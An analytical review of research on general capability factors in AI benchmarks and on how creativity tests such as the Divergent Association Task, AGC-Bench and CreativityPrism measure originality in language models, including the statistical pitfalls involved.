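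Part of the contrast with people comes from the tests. Models don't get tired, and half of these tests had more than 500 questions, which helped make the scores very reliable. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than the 0.45 to 0.50 usual in people. The tests were also less varied than a good intelligence test. Nine of the twelve came from a single exam, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. But a later study, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), found an even stronger factor, at 75%, using ten more varied benchmarks and 156 models.

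*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower figure from Epoch AI's own data, with the first component accounting for about half of the variation in scores. Every benchmark contributes positively to that component. A second component is only just larger than random data would produce. Models score high on it if they are good at long computer tasks but weak on images and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness". Epoch filled in missing scores by averaging those of similar models, so both components are approximate.

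Epoch AI also compared how models rank on different benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics, coding and reasoning were mostly separate abilities in these models, the correlation between categories should be much lower than the correlation within them.

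The factor may be getting weaker. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by release date and analyzed each period separately, using four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component exceeded the share in the last column in only 5% of shuffled tables.

| Period | Models | First component | Shuffled data, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | too few models |
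| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | too few models |

Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation. Until early 2024, developers mostly improved their models by making them larger, which helped with everything. The last period began with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and gain most on hard mathematics and science.

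This is plausible, but the last figure comes from only four models. Even with seven models, one shuffled table in twenty had a first component above 64%, and with four it would happen more often. Strong models also get close to full marks on older benchmarks, which leaves little variation to correlate. The same range restriction weakens correlations among very intelligent people. Krakauer accepts that the evidence for a second factor in the last period is only descriptive. A set of five benchmarks provides slightly better evidence. The first component on these fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, but each of those periods had only seven models.

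### Why the factor may exaggerate generality

Newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will correlate if the models compared were released over several years. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and that models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

If two benchmarks have nothing in common except that scores on both rise with release date, their correlation will be the square root of the product of the two shares of variation that release date explains. In Krakauer's data, release date explains 47% of the variation on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The two would therefore correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, even if they required entirely different abilities. With five such benchmarks, if release date explained 60% of the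 variation on each, the first principal component would explain 68% of the total variation.

Krakauer removed this effect by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its release date. The first component then fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive, so release date explains only part of the general factor.

Some of the rest probably reflects model size. When a developer releases a large model and a small one on the same day, the large one is usually better at everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A statistical model that separated size from capabilities made better predictions on new benchmarks. If so, the factor is still real, because size does cause capability,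 but it may be a better measure of how much developers spent on each model than of how abilities depend on one another.

AI models also learn from overlapping web text, which could give them similar strengths and weaknesses. Many entries on public leaderboards are adapted or merged versions of a few original models, according to *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which studied more than 4,000 entries. Treating related models as independent cases makes the results look more certain than they are. The study still found a general factor, along with a separate factor for each benchmark.

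### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated and developers have to improve each one separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all the abilities.

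In a contingent world, originality would improve only if developers trained for it, so it could fall well behind skills that earn more money, or improve quickly once a developer made it a priority. In a deep world, it would probably improve along with other capabilities, unless it were an exception.

Epoch takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on long coding tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. It sees stronger evidence in the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data. If one ability governed everything, developers would have less reason to pay for separate training in, for example, accounting and law. But they might buy the data anyway, and training on it might still improve other skills.

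One way to tell the worlds apart is to give models an unusual test that their training could not have prepared them for. In a deep world, the scores should follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tests are unusual for a model. Tests that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, which would make general capability look less general than it is.

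A few existing tests come close. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* has 100 positions that appear nowhere else, although chess is common on the web. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to study reasoning, working memory and mental flexibility. Across ten models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with an average of standard benchmarks, as the deep view predicts. One part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. With so few models, the true figure could be as high as about 0.7. A model might also fail the puzzles because it misreads the images rather than because it reasons badly.

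Experiments would be more convincing than correlations. A developer could train a model on one skill, change nothing else and measure whether its other skills improved too. Improvement across skills would favour the deep world, and improvement in only the trained skill would favour the contingent one. The experiment would also directly test whether one skill can change independently of the others, which correlations between finished models can't establish.

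### Can one number describe AI ability?

Some philosophers think the search for a single scale is a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. They argue that there are a great many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them, so another equally reasonable scale could rank the same systems differently. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside failures that few people would make. If they are right, a high score on one kind of test is poor evidence of ability on another.

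The general factor's weights are calculated from the correlations between test scores, but people choose which tests and systems to include. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities correlate weakly. Abilities correlate strongly among language models, but a factor calculated only from generalists can't show how closely abilities correlate across AI systems of every kind. The ECI, for example, requires at least four benchmark scores for each model, which excludes a specialist like AlphaGo.

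Several researchers have looked for more than one factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 early language models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. After Krakauer removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, hard mathematics still correlated with hard science (0.59), and school mathematics with programming (0.53).

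Most of the other correlations became negative, but this is weak evidence for the trade-offs that Krakauer infers, such as knowledge at the expense of programming. When the benchmarks have nearly equal weights, as they did here, removing the first component forces each model's remaining scores to add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below it on another. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The two positive pairs are more informative, but they come from only 19 models.

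### Tasks with one right answer

Adding axes doesn't help with creativity if the benchmarks never measured it. Almost all of them consist of tasks with one right answer or an automatic check. Ilić and Gignac used only multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems with definite answers. The ECI includes science exams, mathematics problems and programming tasks that a model passes or fails. According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI left out WebDev Arena, where people vote for the better of two web applications, because each benchmark needs a score between 0 and 1.

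Some of these tasks may well require new ideas. A hard mathematics problem can call for an approach that the model has never seen, and there are many ways to fix a piece of software. But an ingenious solution gets the same mark as a routine one, and a model loses no marks for giving the same correct answer every time. The general factor therefore mostly measures convergent thinking. The existing benchmarks can't show whether adding tests of originality and output variety would barely change the first component or produce a large second one.

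## What creativity tests measure when a language model takes them

Researchers usually measure originality in language models with tests that psychologists designed for people. The models often score well, but so do simple programs that nobody would call creative. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of creativity in a model than in a person.

### The main tests

| Test | Sample item | Sample answer |
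|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | List creative uses for a brick | A paperweight |
| Divergent Association Task (DAT) | Name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible | Volcano, violin, democracy, carpet, bacteria, and so on |
| Conditional DAT | Do the same, but relate every noun to "unity" | Fragmentation, harmony, coalition, and so on |
| Association chains | Start with "rock" and let each word suggest the next | Stone, pebble, beach, sand, hourglass, time, and so on |
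| Remote Associates Test | Find one word that goes with "cream", "skate" and "water" | Ice |

Human raters usually have to score the Alternate Uses Task, whereas a computer can score the DAT in an instant. It represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which it derives from the words that tend to appear nearby in a large collection of text. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is close to 1 for words that people use in similar contexts and close to 0 for unrelated words. The score is

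DAT score = 100 × the average of (1 − cosine) over all pairs of words

Suppose a list has three words, "shoes", "soccer" and "rosemary". If "shoes" and "soccer" have a cosine of 0.4 and the other two pairs have cosines of 0.1, the distances are 60, 90 and 90, and the score is their average, 80. Researchers usually score the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs.

The formula rewards difference alone, although the standard definition of creativity also requires appropriateness. Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, introduced the conditional test to fix this. It has a second score:

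appropriateness = 100 × the average of (1 + cosine between the cue and each word)

A model passes if its words are significantly closer to the cues than random nouns are. The DAT formula then ranks the models that pass.

In an association chain, the score is the average distance between each new word and all the words before it. "Rock", "stone" and "pebble" add little distance, but the chain above gains more when it reaches "hourglass" and "time". The conditional DAT requires some convergent thinking because every word has to fit the cue. The Remote Associates Test measures convergent thinking, and its answers are either right or wrong. When Schapiro and colleagues gave models 30 of its questions, GPT-4.1 answered 29 correctly and the very small Llama 3.2 1B answered none.

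### High scores without creativity

Schapiro and colleagues also wrote a short program to take the DAT. It picks a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then keeps adding whichever noun is least similar, on average, to those it has already picked. Programmers call this a greedy algorithm, because it takes the best option at each step without planning ahead. It averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for 55 language models and 78.4 for people. (The comparison with people is not exact, because their scores came from one set of embeddings and the others were averages over three.)

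The program can look up the distances that determine the score. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) point out in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* that a language model can't, so it needs some knowledge of what words mean. The program's result shows that a high score doesn't require creativity, but it doesn't show that models cheat.

Even randomly chosen words score well. Nakajima and colleagues drew 500 lists of nouns from WordNet, a large database of English words, and no family of models scored higher than these lists at any temperature. They used newer embeddings; the standard ones tend to exaggerate how distant rare words are. They also asked models to "maximize the Divergent Association Task (DAT) score" without explaining how the scoring works. Most families scored higher than with the normal instructions, which suggests that the models had learned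 about the test in training.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that every model they checked scored higher with the DAT instructions than when asked for any ten words, so the models were not simply producing random lists.

The test makes more sense for people, who can't easily pick words at random from a dictionary. Someone who has just thought of "dog" is likely to think of "cat" next, so finding a distant word takes some effort. In the research that Schapiro and colleagues review, people's DAT scores correlate at 0.32 to 0.51 with their scores on the Alternate Uses Task. Those scores correlate at about 0.2 with people's self-reported creative achievements. Together, these correlations are weak evidence that the DAT predicts creative achievement even in people, and researchers can't assume that either correlation holds for models.

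Language models may also have been trained on the tests. Psychologists have used the Alternate Uses Task for decades, and many sample answers are online. The Remote Associates questions that GPT-4.1 did so well on came from a set published in 2003, and it would get the same score whether it worked out the answers or remembered them. Everyone who takes the DAT gets the same question, so a model could do well by memorising one good list. GPT-5.4's frequent use of "quasar" would be consistent with memorisation but does not prove it. Memorising answers to the conditional test would be harder, because Nakajima and colleagues used 539 different cues.

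Another difference is that a model can easily produce a long list of ideas. A person taking the Alternate Uses Task has a few minutes and gets tired, so a long list is some evidence of mental agility. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu et al., 2025) notes that the number of ideas is much less informative for models. A longer list can also distort originality scores. If each idea has a 5% chance of impressing the judges, someone who lists eight ideas has a 34% chance of impressing them at least once, while a model that lists fifty has a 92% chance, even though its ideas are no better on average. A fair comparison would use the same number of ideas from people and models or score the average idea.

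### Comparisons with people

Early results made language models look exceptionally creative. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the Divergent Association Task (DAT). *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models...* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 151 people on three tests. It found that GPT-4's answers were more original on average, even after controlling for the number of ideas.

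Other studies have disagreed, partly because they scored the answers differently. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) conclude in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons of divergent thinking. But the advantage ranged from modest (about 0.5 standard deviations) to very large (about 2.6).

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues made the largest comparison, using DAT scores from 100,000 people and from models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but none beat the average for the top half of people. At its best temperature setting, GPT-4 outscored 72% of people, well below the earlier figure of 96%. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* also found that people had the highest DAT scores, but it found no average advantage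 for models.

The comparison with the top groups puts models at a disadvantage, because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose those groups by their scores on the same test. Some people reached the top tenth partly by luck. In a bell curve, the top tenth average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the test's reliability were 0.7, the same people would average only about 1.2 on a retest. Luck has almost no effect on each model's average, which came from 500 answers.

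Newer models have also closed much of the gap, and the best are now roughly level with the top tenth of people on the DAT. Schapiro and colleagues report an average of 91.7 for GPT-5.4. They give an average of 78.4 and a standard deviation of 6.4 for people, so if people's scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth average about 89.6, below GPT-5.4. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, found a higher average of 80.9 among 26,585 people, which would put the top tenth at about 92.4, just above GPT-5.4. The greedy algorithm still scores higher than both the best models and the top tenth of people.

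On other tasks, the result depends heavily on which people the models are compared with. In *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025), leading models matched a representative sample of American adults on association chains but scored below professional actors. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that people's haikus and film synopses covered a wider range of meanings than GPT-4's, but the writers were probably skilled, and GPT-4 is now an old model.

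Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, compared newer models with a less select group of writers. They asked people to rate 100 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 100 by models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, without telling them which were which. The average creativity ratings were 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the models' stories, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

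### When the words must also be relevant

Larger models tend to do better on the ordinary DAT. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, the largest with more than 100,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Within the same family, models with ten times as many parameters scored about 1.5 points higher, roughly a quarter of the standard deviation of human scores. The gains shrank as models grew. This may be partly because the test leaves little room near the top, since even a program designed to maximise distance averages only 94.

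Nakajima and colleagues got a different result with the conditional test. Every model passed the appropriateness check, but the smaller, cheaper families generally scored highest. The larger, more advanced ones chose words that were closer to the cue and therefore closer to one another. If this means that creativity falls as capability rises, it is strong evidence that the two are separable.

Small models' higher rankings may not mean that they are more creative. Once a model has passed the threshold for appropriateness, the ranking ignores that quality, so a model can score higher by choosing words that are only loosely related to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues also tried a measure that gives credit for both novelty and appropriateness. They drew a line between the results for random words and those for the most obvious associations, then measured how far above the line each model scored.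 The results were mixed, with a slight advantage for the advanced families. Whether small models look more creative depends on how much weight the measure gives to appropriateness.

The pattern is also inconsistent in the larger set of models that Schapiro and colleagues gave the conditional test. GPT-4o mini scored 71.5, ahead of the full-sized GPT-4o at 66.3, as Nakajima and colleagues would predict. But GPT-5.4 scored 68.6, ahead of its mini version at 65.5 and its nano version at 63.2.

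Nakajima and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and safe makes their answers more appropriate but less original. They did not test this by training the same model in different ways, and the model families they compared differ in many other respects.

### Who judges the answers

Word distances can't measure the quality of a story or a research idea, so someone has to judge it, and people often disagree. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between human raters with kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.65 for alternative uses of objects but between 0.40 and 0.48 for most aspects of creative writing. These figures slightly overstate how well people agree, because the study dropped any measure on which agreement was below 0.4.

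Language models are much cheaper judges than people, and many rankings depend on them. In EQ-Bench, a popular test of creative writing, Claude Sonnet compares the models' stories. Hou and colleagues checked their own model judges by leaving out one human rater at a time and testing whether the model or the missing person agreed more closely with the remaining raters. A model passed if it came out ahead in more than half of these comparisons, with a small allowance in its favour. All the judges they kept passed.

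But passing means only that a model is about as good as one more human rater, which is a low standard when people agree only moderately with each other. Hou and colleagues also tried other judges when their first choice failed, and most of their human raters were computer scientists, not experts in creative work.

Lu and colleagues are much more critical. When they changed the question from whether a solution to a practical problem was "conventional" to whether it was "unconventional", about 20% of the judge's verdicts contradicted its earlier ones. Judgements of the same item agreed across three runs only 40% of the time. For research papers, a model's scores for contribution correlated with human reviewers' scores at 0.16, and the best model reached only 0.23.

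Lu and colleagues' result for creative writing is less damning than it first appears. The judge had to separate 150 film plots by people from 150 by models, and its accuracy was 51%, barely better than chance. It failed because it rarely scored a plot high enough to count as creative, and only three of the human plots qualified. But the human plots averaged 2.69 on its scale and the model plots 2.02, so a lower pass mark would probably have separated them better. The labels used to measure accuracy were also rough, because Lu and colleagues counted every human plot as creative and every model plot as uncreative.

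Research papers showed no such difference, with accepted papers averaging 2.84 and rejected ones 2.85. However, conference acceptance is also an imperfect measure of creativity.

Some model judges rate text written by models higher than text written by people. When Tutone and colleagues had a model judge their 200 stories, it rated the model-written ones higher on all eleven qualities. It gave them 4.90 for novelty, against 4.20 for the human-written stories, while human raters' novelty scores showed no significant difference. It also gave every model-written story full marks for creativity, so those scores can't show which model is the most creative.

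The judge's scores varied more among the human-written stories, but its rankings of those stories had a correlation with people's rankings of only 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The study used a single judge, and Lu and colleagues found the opposite preference, so the bias probably depends on the judge and the task.

A judge can be consistent without being reliable. For example, a judge that always prefers long, detailed stories would be perfectly consistent. In a small comparison by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, GPT-4's ratings of creative texts were more consistent with each other than human experts' ratings were, but they agreed less well with the experts' ratings.

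### New to the model, the judge or the world

Hou and colleagues point out that any measure of novelty depends on what an idea is compared to. An idea can be new to the model that produced it, to the person who judges it, or to the world.

To check whether an idea is new to the model, researchers need to search its training data, which most developers keep private. As a partial substitute, the Creativity Index searches a public collection of web text for matching strings of words and gives a high score to text with few matches. But this measures how new the wording is, and a model can express an old idea in new words. Lu and colleagues found that the index distinguished human stories from model-written ones but gave the same average score to accepted and rejected papers. Tutone and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the index and readers' ratings of creativity. A better approach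 is to set problems whose solutions appeared only after the model's training data was collected, though an unpublished or obscure version may still have been in the data.

Most creativity tests measure whether an idea is new to the judge. This is the easiest kind of novelty to check, because researchers only have to show an answer to several people without saying where it came from. An idea that seems new to a student may be routine to a specialist, so technical ideas need expert judges. Judges also need to see many answers from the same model, or they will miss repetition, such as GPT-5.4's use of "quasar".

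Nobody can prove that an idea is new to the world. A search can show that an idea is old, but finding no earlier example is weaker evidence that it is new, since one may exist in an unpublished draft, another language or a field that uses different terms. Some tests compare an answer with a set of known solutions. In one task used by Hou and colleagues, a model is given several solutions to a mathematics problem and has to find a different one. Its solution may differ from those in the set and still be familiar to mathematicians. To check a claimed discovery, experts have to search the literature and ask others in the field, and they may still disagree about who had the idea first.

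The kind of novelty that matters depends on the purpose. A proof that a model works out for itself shows the same ability whether or not someone else found it first, but it adds to what people know only if nobody had found it before.

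## Creativity scores after general capability is accounted for

Language models that score well on creativity tests usually score well on general tests too, but the strength of this relationship varies widely, and models with higher general scores can produce less varied output. To find out whether creativity tests measure anything beyond general capability, researchers try to remove its effect from the scores. This is difficult because no single test measures general capability well and because competence is part of creativity.

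### One factor behind many creativity tests

*AGC-Bench* is the largest collection of creativity tests for language models. Beaty and colleagues screened 3,101 papers, found 497 separate benchmarks, got 78 working and used 67 in their analysis. They tested 83 models on up to 50 questions from each dataset. Where a dataset needed a judge, two language models from a pool of three rated each answer, and a statistical correction accounted for differences in the judges' leniency.

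The six domains were brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language and humour. The first component had a variance of 4.89 out of a possible 6, or 81.5%, which implies an average correlation of 0.78 between domains. No other component had a variance above 0.47. Some models still had clear specialities. Kimi K2.5, for example, came first in problem solving but was outside the top five in every other domain.

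*CreativityPrism* seems to contradict this result. Hou and colleagues tested 17 models on eight tasks, using 17 measures of performance. The average correlation was 0.49 between measures from the same domain and 0.34 between measures from different domains. They concluded that doing well in one kind of creative work rarely carries over to another.

Much of the disagreement comes from averaging. A domain score in *AGC-Bench* combines about 11 datasets, and averaging cancels out whatever is peculiar to each one. If every pair of datasets has a correlation of r, the correlation between two averages of n datasets is

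correlation between averages = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

When each average covers 11 datasets, a correlation of only 0.24 between single datasets is enough to produce a correlation of 0.78 between domains. The same reasoning applied to the figures from *CreativityPrism* gives a correlation of about 0.63 between domains and a first component of about 69%. So a model's average across many creative tasks is a good predictor of its average across many others, even though its score on one task is a much weaker predictor of its score on another.

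In *CreativityPrism*, measures of novelty correlated least with each other. One measure rewards surprising transitions between the sentences of a story, another rewards programming techniques that human solutions don't use, and their correlation was −0.25. The programming measure also gives high scores to broken code, which lacks the usual techniques because it doesn't work.

*AGC-Bench* scores 58 of its 78 datasets with formulas, such as checking for an exact match with a reference answer or counting the words shared with it. These methods reward the expected answer, so some of the "creativity" in the benchmark may be convergent thinking. Beaty and colleagues found that a single factor explained 73.6% of the variation in the datasets scored by formulas and 85.5% in those scored by judges. The factor therefore doesn't come from one method of scoring, but it could still be general capability,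 which would help models on both kinds of dataset.

### How closely creativity follows capability

The correlations of 0.55 with letter puzzles and 0.62 with MMLU-Pro are near the lower end of those Beaty and colleagues report. They also compared their creativity score with model size and with tests collected by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The table gives rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores.

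| Measure | Rank correlation with creativity | Models |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 0.85 | 35 |
| Artificial Analysis coding index | 0.78 | 69 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 0.77 | 74 |
| Total parameters | 0.69 | 42 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.62 | 57 |
| Letter puzzles | 0.55 | 82 |
| Artificial Analysis mathematics index | 0.53 | 53 |
| Parameters in use for each token | 0.37 | 42 |

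General capability is a mixture of abilities, so the Intelligence Index, which combines reasoning, knowledge and coding, is a better comparison than the letter puzzles for testing whether creativity is separable from it. Beaty and colleagues prefer the puzzles because they want to isolate reasoning. The ordinary correlation between creativity scores and the index is 0.67, which leaves 55% of the variation in creativity scores unaccounted for. Creativity is therefore separable in the weakest sense, though less so than the headline figures suggest.

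Hou and colleagues compared seven large models, including versions of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, with ten smaller ones that researchers can run themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the large models scored higher by 0.24 in mathematics and coding, 0.18 in creative writing and only 0.07 in divergent thinking. The paper's abstract says that large models have "no significant advantage" in divergent thinking, but the difference was significant in the paper's own statistical test (p = 0.004). Scores in this domain varied so little that the gap of 0.07 was nearly twice the typical spread within each group. Divergent thinking seems to follow capability less closely than the other domains do, but it isn't independent of it.

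### Why removing one test proves little

Beaty and colleagues argue that their creativity factor reflects more than reasoning ability. They predicted each model's score in each domain from its score on the letter puzzles, then repeated the analysis on the prediction errors. The first component still accounted for 76.8% of the variation.

Most of the factor would remain after this test even if models had no separate creative ability. As an invented example, suppose that general capability is the only thing any of the scores have in common. Each creativity domain correlates with it at 0.9, and the letter puzzles, which measure it less well, correlate with it at 0.6. The correlation between any two scores is then the product of their correlations with general capability, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for two domains and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for a domain and the puzzles.

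The correlation between two domains after removing the puzzles is called a partial correlation. When both domains have the same correlation with the puzzles, the formula is

partial correlation = (correlation between domains − p²) / (1 − p²)

where p is each domain's correlation with the puzzles. The result is (0.81 − 0.54²) / (1 − 0.54²), or about 0.73. The puzzles measure general capability so imperfectly that removing them leaves most of it in the creativity scores. With six domains, the first component falls from 84% to 78% of the variation, much like the fall from 81.5% to 76.8% in the real data.

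The similarity doesn't show that general capability explains everything in the real data either. The partial correlation depends only on the two numbers in the formula, so controlling for a test that correlates at about 0.5 with every domain was almost certain to leave a large factor, no matter how many abilities there are.

The evidence that creativity scores add to predictions has the same problem. The correlation between creativity scores and agreement with human ratings was 0.66 before the controls for reasoning and knowledge and 0.34 after them. Suppose that agreement with people's ratings correlates with general capability at 0.7 in the invented example, and that researchers remove two tests that each correlate with it at 0.6. A creativity domain would still correlate with the ratings at 0.46, although creativity adds nothing of its own. (Rating other people's work is also a different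 skill from producing original work.)

### A better test of separability

Researchers could learn more by using several measures of general capability and checking how closely those measures correlate with each other. In the invented example, two capability tests that each correlate with general capability at 0.6 would correlate with each other at 0.36. The usual correction for unreliable tests can then use the correlations within each group of tests:

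corrected correlation = 0.54 / √(0.81 × 0.36) = 1

A corrected correlation of 1 means that the creativity tests and the capability tests measure the same thing. If the two capability tests instead correlated with each other at 0.64, the corrected correlation would be 0.54 / √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.75, which would suggest two overlapping abilities. A correlation of 0.54 between creativity and capability tests can thus fit either a single ability or two overlapping ones.

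The letter puzzles and MMLU-Pro both have ordinary correlations of about 0.53 with the overall score in *AGC-Bench*. If they correlate with each other at 0.68, the typical figure Epoch AI found for benchmarks of different kinds, the corrected correlation between creativity and capability is about 0.66. If they correlate at 0.3, the corrected correlation is almost 1. A correlation near 0.68 seems more likely, given how strongly most benchmarks correlate, but Epoch AI's models spanned a longer period of AI progress and so varied more in ability, which tends to raise correlations.

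A full analysis would also have to include model size. Kearns argues that ordinary factor analysis ignores size, while the usual methods of predicting scores from size ignore measurement error. Kearns's alternative assumes that size affects a model's abilities, that those abilities affect its scores, and that every score contains some error. Researchers could fit this kind of statistical model to creativity tests and ordinary benchmarks together, then check whether adding a separate creativity factor improves predictions for tests they held back. They should leave out creativity tests with only one right answer and avoid treating five versions of Claude as five independent cases. One obstacle is that developers have published parameter counts for only 42 of the 83 models in *AGC-Bench*.

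### Telling models to be creative

Beaty and colleagues used five tasks: finding uses for objects, proposing scientific ideas, solving design problems, completing metaphors and writing short stories. The instruction to "be creative" had a larger effect (1.40 standard deviations) than switching on reasoning (0.34). They take this as evidence that the tasks measure creativity and not reasoning.

Both effects are measured in standard deviations of the changes in score, not of the scores themselves, so the first was not necessarily four times as large as the second. An average gain of 7 points is an effect of 1.40 if the gains have a standard deviation of 5, but 0.35 if they have a standard deviation of 20. The instruction to be creative had a more consistent effect, but reasoning could have produced a similar average gain that varied more from model to model, especially since the two experiments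 used different models.

The scores also came from embeddings and measured the answers' novelty and variety, but not their quality. A separate check found 99.4% of the answers valid, but valid answers aren't necessarily useful. Models, like people, may simply have learned from the instruction what to aim for.

Results from these five tasks may not apply to the rest of *AGC-Bench*. Of the 80 models tested on both, Ministral 8B ranked 69th on the full benchmark but 3rd on the five tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.56, lower than the full benchmark's correlation of 0.77 with the Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability.

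Beaty and colleagues also compared people with models on the five tasks. After removing invalid entries, they had results from 201 people and 80 models. The best person scored 0.65 and the best model, Kimi K2, scored 0.53. This is weak evidence that the most creative people are still ahead, because a larger group is more likely to contain an exceptional score. People made up about the same share of the top 30 as of the whole sample. In their ideas for a brick, the best person and the best model both joked about phones that no longer work.

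Models' results were more consistent across the five tasks than people's. Beaty and colleagues measured consistency with alpha, which rises as scores on different tasks correlate more strongly. Alpha was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for people, which implies average correlations between tasks of about 0.26 and 0.13. Part of the difference may arise because people get tired or bored, which makes their scores less reliable. The models' average of 0.26 is still far below the 0.78 between domains of the full benchmark, as expected when comparing single tasks.

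### Which creativity tests add to a prediction

Schapiro and colleagues also use a single test, MMLU-Pro, to adjust for general capability, but they compare several creativity tests on the same outcomes. They report each test's validity (its unadjusted correlation with an outcome) and its specificity (the correlation that remains after the adjustment).

Three of their outcomes are rankings of creative writing. Users vote on answers in Chatbot Arena, while language models judge the stories in EQ-Bench and Mazur. In Mazur, they check how well a story uses required elements. In Kombine, models produce analogies and blends of unrelated things. In LiveIdeaBench, a model receives one scientific keyword and proposes a research idea, which a panel of language models rates for qualities such as originality and feasibility. In the table, the first number in each pair is validity and the second is specificity.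 An asterisk marks statistically significant specificity.

| Outcome | Correlation with MMLU-Pro | Divergent Association Task | Association chains | Remote Associates Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena writing | 0.87 | 0.49, 0.39* | 0.71, 0.41* | 0.62, 0.15 |
| EQ-Bench writing | 0.77 | 0.76, 0.53* | 0.71, 0.30 | 0.44, 0.08 |
| Mazur writing | 0.47 | 0.61, 0.68* | 0.76, 0.52* | 0.51, 0.28 |
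| Kombine | 0.61 | 0.69, 0.32 | 0.70, 0.22 | 0.58, 0.14 |
| LiveIdeaBench | 0.18 | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.44, 0.28 | 0.23, 0.07 |

The Remote Associates Test, which has one right answer to each question, predicts creative writing fairly well on its own but adds almost nothing once MMLU-Pro scores are taken into account. The Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for unrelated nouns, keeps most of its predictive power after the same adjustment. A simple program can outscore all the language models on the DAT, but the test can still be useful for comparing them as long as they don't use the program's method.

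This contrast is better evidence for separability than the surviving factor in *AGC-Bench*. If the tests and the outcomes shared only general capability, every test would keep the same fraction of its validity after the adjustment, even with an imperfect measure such as MMLU-Pro. For Chatbot Arena, the DAT keeps about 80% of its validity and the Remote Associates Test about 24%. The DAT also keeps a much larger fraction on the other two writing benchmarks. It therefore seems to measure something that helps with writing and that the Remote Associates Test mostly misses.

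The evidence is still fairly weak. The specificity figures come from about 40 models for Chatbot Arena and at most 21 for Mazur, and the three writing benchmarks include many of the same models. The results also depend on how researchers measure the distance between words. With the embeddings psychologists normally use for the DAT, the test's specificity is significant only for Mazur.

The part of DAT scores that MMLU-Pro doesn't explain may not reflect creativity. Larger models in the same family usually do better on the DAT, and they may also know more unusual words and write better prose. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model built for reasoning, averaged 76 on the test, compared with 88 for the older GPT-4 Turbo. If reasoning training raises MMLU-Pro scores without improving prose, high DAT scores may indicate large models whose capability MMLU-Pro understates.

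The correlation of only 0.18 between LiveIdeaBench and MMLU-Pro scores doesn't establish that creativity is separable from general capability, though it looks like the strongest evidence for it. With about 22 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.56. The correlation would also be low if the judges couldn't reliably tell good research ideas from bad ones. Nor does it show that a general creative ability explains LiveIdeaBench scores, since none of the tests in the table significantly improves predictions of those scores.

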